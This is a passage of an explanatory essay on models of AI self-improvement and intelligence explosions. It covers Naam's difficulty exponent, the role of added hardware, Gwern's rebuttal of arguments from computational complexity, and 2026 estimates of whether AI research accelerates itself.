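The infinite growth for k below 1 comes from treating improvement as continuous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* studies feedback in separate rounds, each of which takes some time, such as the months needed to train a new model. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so intelligence stays finite however large the gains are. It can still grow faster than any exponential. Infinite growth requires the rounds to shrink towards zero, as in an example that goes back to Solomonoff. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then half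 a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but no real factory or training run could keep speeding up like this.

### Adding hardware

The model so far has a fixed amount of hardware. If the system has H times as much hardware and does research H times as fast, the equation becomes

dI/dt = H · I^(2−k) / k.

Suppose outside investment doubles H every year. Intelligence then eventually grows exponentially too for every k above 1, but more slowly when k is larger. It doubles every six months if k is 1.5, every year if k is 2, and every two years if k is 3.

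*Why AI may not foom* considers an AI that spends half its effort improving its software and half earning money to buy more computers. If hardware grows in proportion to intelligence, the exponent in the growth equation rises from 2 − k to 3 − k. Growth is then exponential instead of steady at k = 2, and faster than exponential only if k is below 2.

According to the same post, an AI would improve slowly without extra hardware. The post assumes that the AI matches the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research. Like them, the AI adds one year's worth of progress each year, or 1/80 of the total. At that rate of return, its software doubles in quality in about 55 years (the post gives 58). But an AI with four times the hardware would improve itself four times as fast.

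### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that intelligence has a natural scale. In the graphs in his follow-up post, Naam defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so an AI of intelligence 2 by definition does this research twice as fast as an AI of intelligence 1. This gives k a meaning, but it means that I measures only research speed. Doubling I may not double a system's ability in medicine or politics. The exponent would be different on another scale, such as Elo points or the length of tasks a system can complete.

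A single constant k is also a strong assumption, because research might be easy up to some level and very hard beyond it. Naam mentions that the difficulty could be exponential, in which case intelligence would grow little faster than the logarithm of time.

### The argument from hard problems in general

Some critics reach a broader conclusion, that computational complexity would keep even a very intelligent AI from having much effect on the world. Gwern reconstructs their reasoning in eight steps:

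1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Such tasks are solvable only for small instances.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. A slightly greater reward has only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent therefore has only small long-term consequences.
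7. If each AI has small consequences, then so do all AIs together.
8. The arrival of intelligent AIs therefore has only small long-term consequences.

He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five questionable or false.

He replies to the first step that the proofs of difficulty concern exact answers in the worst case. Typical instances and nearly perfect answers can take far fewer steps, as the travelling salesman problem shows. An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly does well once someone paints lines or puts barcodes on the floor. A commenter under *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that engineers manage to design processors, even though finding a design by trying combinations would look hopeless. This suggests that design can be feasible even when the number of possible designs is vast, though processors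 may happen to be easier to design than minds.

Gwern argues against the third step that two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ by a large constant factor, for example because one has better code, special chips or far more computers. But when a task takes exponential time, such advantages only slightly increase the size of the problem an agent can solve. So the third step holds for tasks that really are exponential, and Gwern's objection succeeds mainly for other tasks.

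His strongest reply, to the fourth step, is that a small advantage can decide a contest. In his example, the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen's best rating was 2,882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If every game has a winner, it wins a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. These percentages are approximate because computer and human ratings are only roughly comparable. In biology, a larger example is that humans have 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as cats. Humans, unlike cats, have remade much of the planet, even though the benefit per neuron probably fell as brains grew.

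The fifth step does not account for compounding. If two agents start with equal resources and one's grow 1% a year faster, that agent has about 2.7 times as much after a century. The seventh step does not account for how many copies of an AI can run. A human Go champion takes 15 years or more to train, whereas developers can copy a trained system onto as many computers as they own. A million copies that each have a small effect can have a large effect together.

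Gwern concludes that the argument is highly unlikely to be right. His replies show that small consequences do not follow from the difficulty of the problems, but they do not show that the consequences will be large. He acknowledges that a serious estimate would have to connect how well algorithms perform with abilities on many tasks, and those abilities with economic or military results.

### Tasks that stay hard for everyone

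Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that if P differs from NP, that limits human brains as well as machines. Aaronson adds that to defeat humanity, robots would only need heuristics (imperfect rules of thumb) that are better than the ones evolution gave people. They would not have to solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

In an online exchange with Gwern, lazygraduatestudent, a complexity researcher, argues for taking the limits more seriously. The researcher accepts Gwern's points about constant factors and typical cases but argues that many problems are hard both in theory and in practice. One example is predicting chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days. Another is working out who would win from a random Go position with perfect play. The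 researcher would not be surprised if a quantum computer the size of the galaxy could not solve one such position before the end of the universe. Predicting exactly how people will react to a political manoeuvre might also be impossible.

Gwern answers that one can predict stable processes and control unstable ones, an idea the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann. A system that could steer the weather would have less need to forecast it. The researcher replies that solving Go is hard but not unstable, and Gwern responds that random Go positions do not come up naturally.

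They disagree in a similar way about cryptography. The researcher expects that people could send messages that even a superintelligent AI could not decode. Gwern points out that spies usually avoid the mathematics and attack the computers at either end. But the researcher notes that if an AI needs physical access to a device, people can plan for that limit. The two positions are largely compatible. Some tasks probably stay out of reach for every agent, so forecasts should not treat a superintelligent AI as all-powerful. But those tasks do not protect people from an AI that is better at everything else. The researcher agrees that a superintelligent AI might consistently crush humans at Go without solving the game.

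Returning to Naam's question, the researcher also warns that if people take 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, that AI might need another 100 years to improve its own design by a factor of two, even with much more computing power.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough AI research for economists to attempt an answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a system to the same level. Higher efficiency changes how hard the next idea is to find, and it also makes AI more capable, which helps research.

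They measure both effects with *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Let a be the direct elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to efficiency, b its elasticity with respect to AI capability, and c the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing if

a + b · c > 1.

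In industries from farming to semiconductors, a alone has been well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. For AI research to accelerate under its own power, AI's contribution, b · c, would have to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point on this index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, so AI research does not yet seem to do so. They add that the figure has been rising lately and may soon pass the threshold.

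In the simple growth model, 9% against a threshold of 15% would correspond to a k of about 1.6 or 1.7. This isn't a measurement of k, because human researchers still do much of the work and the estimate would change as AI took over more of it. The inputs are also very uncertain, including the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates of efficiency growth at the frontier range from about 2.5-fold a year for one stage of training to tenfold for the whole process. If research effort triples each year, roughly in line with the growth in staff and chips, the return is between 0.8 and 2.1. Other things being equal, a return 1.7 times as high would lower the threshold from 15% to 9%.

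Better figures would have to come from the laboratories, whose published data are self-reported. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites Anthropic to show that AI helps write the code for new AI systems, and the 9% estimate relies on reported speed-ups among engineers. Neither directly shows how much AI speeds up research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, an AI that did all of it instantly would only double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power the laboratories use to run AI for research, and they ask the laboratories to publish this figure and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

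Bottlenecks could also turn an acceleration into a short spurt. Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, the total would only halve. Shortages of computing for experiments, data or human judgement could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes very good at optimising algorithms but improves little at work that is harder to check. However, revenue from better AI pays for more chips, which makes acceleration easier, as in the model with growing hardware.

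Rapid progress alone does not show which of these is happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. This growth can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast without it, for example because investment is growing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that measurements over a limited range cannot settle whether growth will become explosive, because returns may change at higher levels.

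Hertling compares the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities. Whether AI can accelerate its own development without more staff or hardware depends on k, which nobody has measured. A forecast of infinite growth needs both k below 1 and ever shorter rounds. But AI can surpass people at any value of k in the table, and even under Naam's revised rule it becomes four times as intelligent as the team that built the first AI. A speed-up can also matter without causing further speed-ups. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring what would otherwise have taken a decade.
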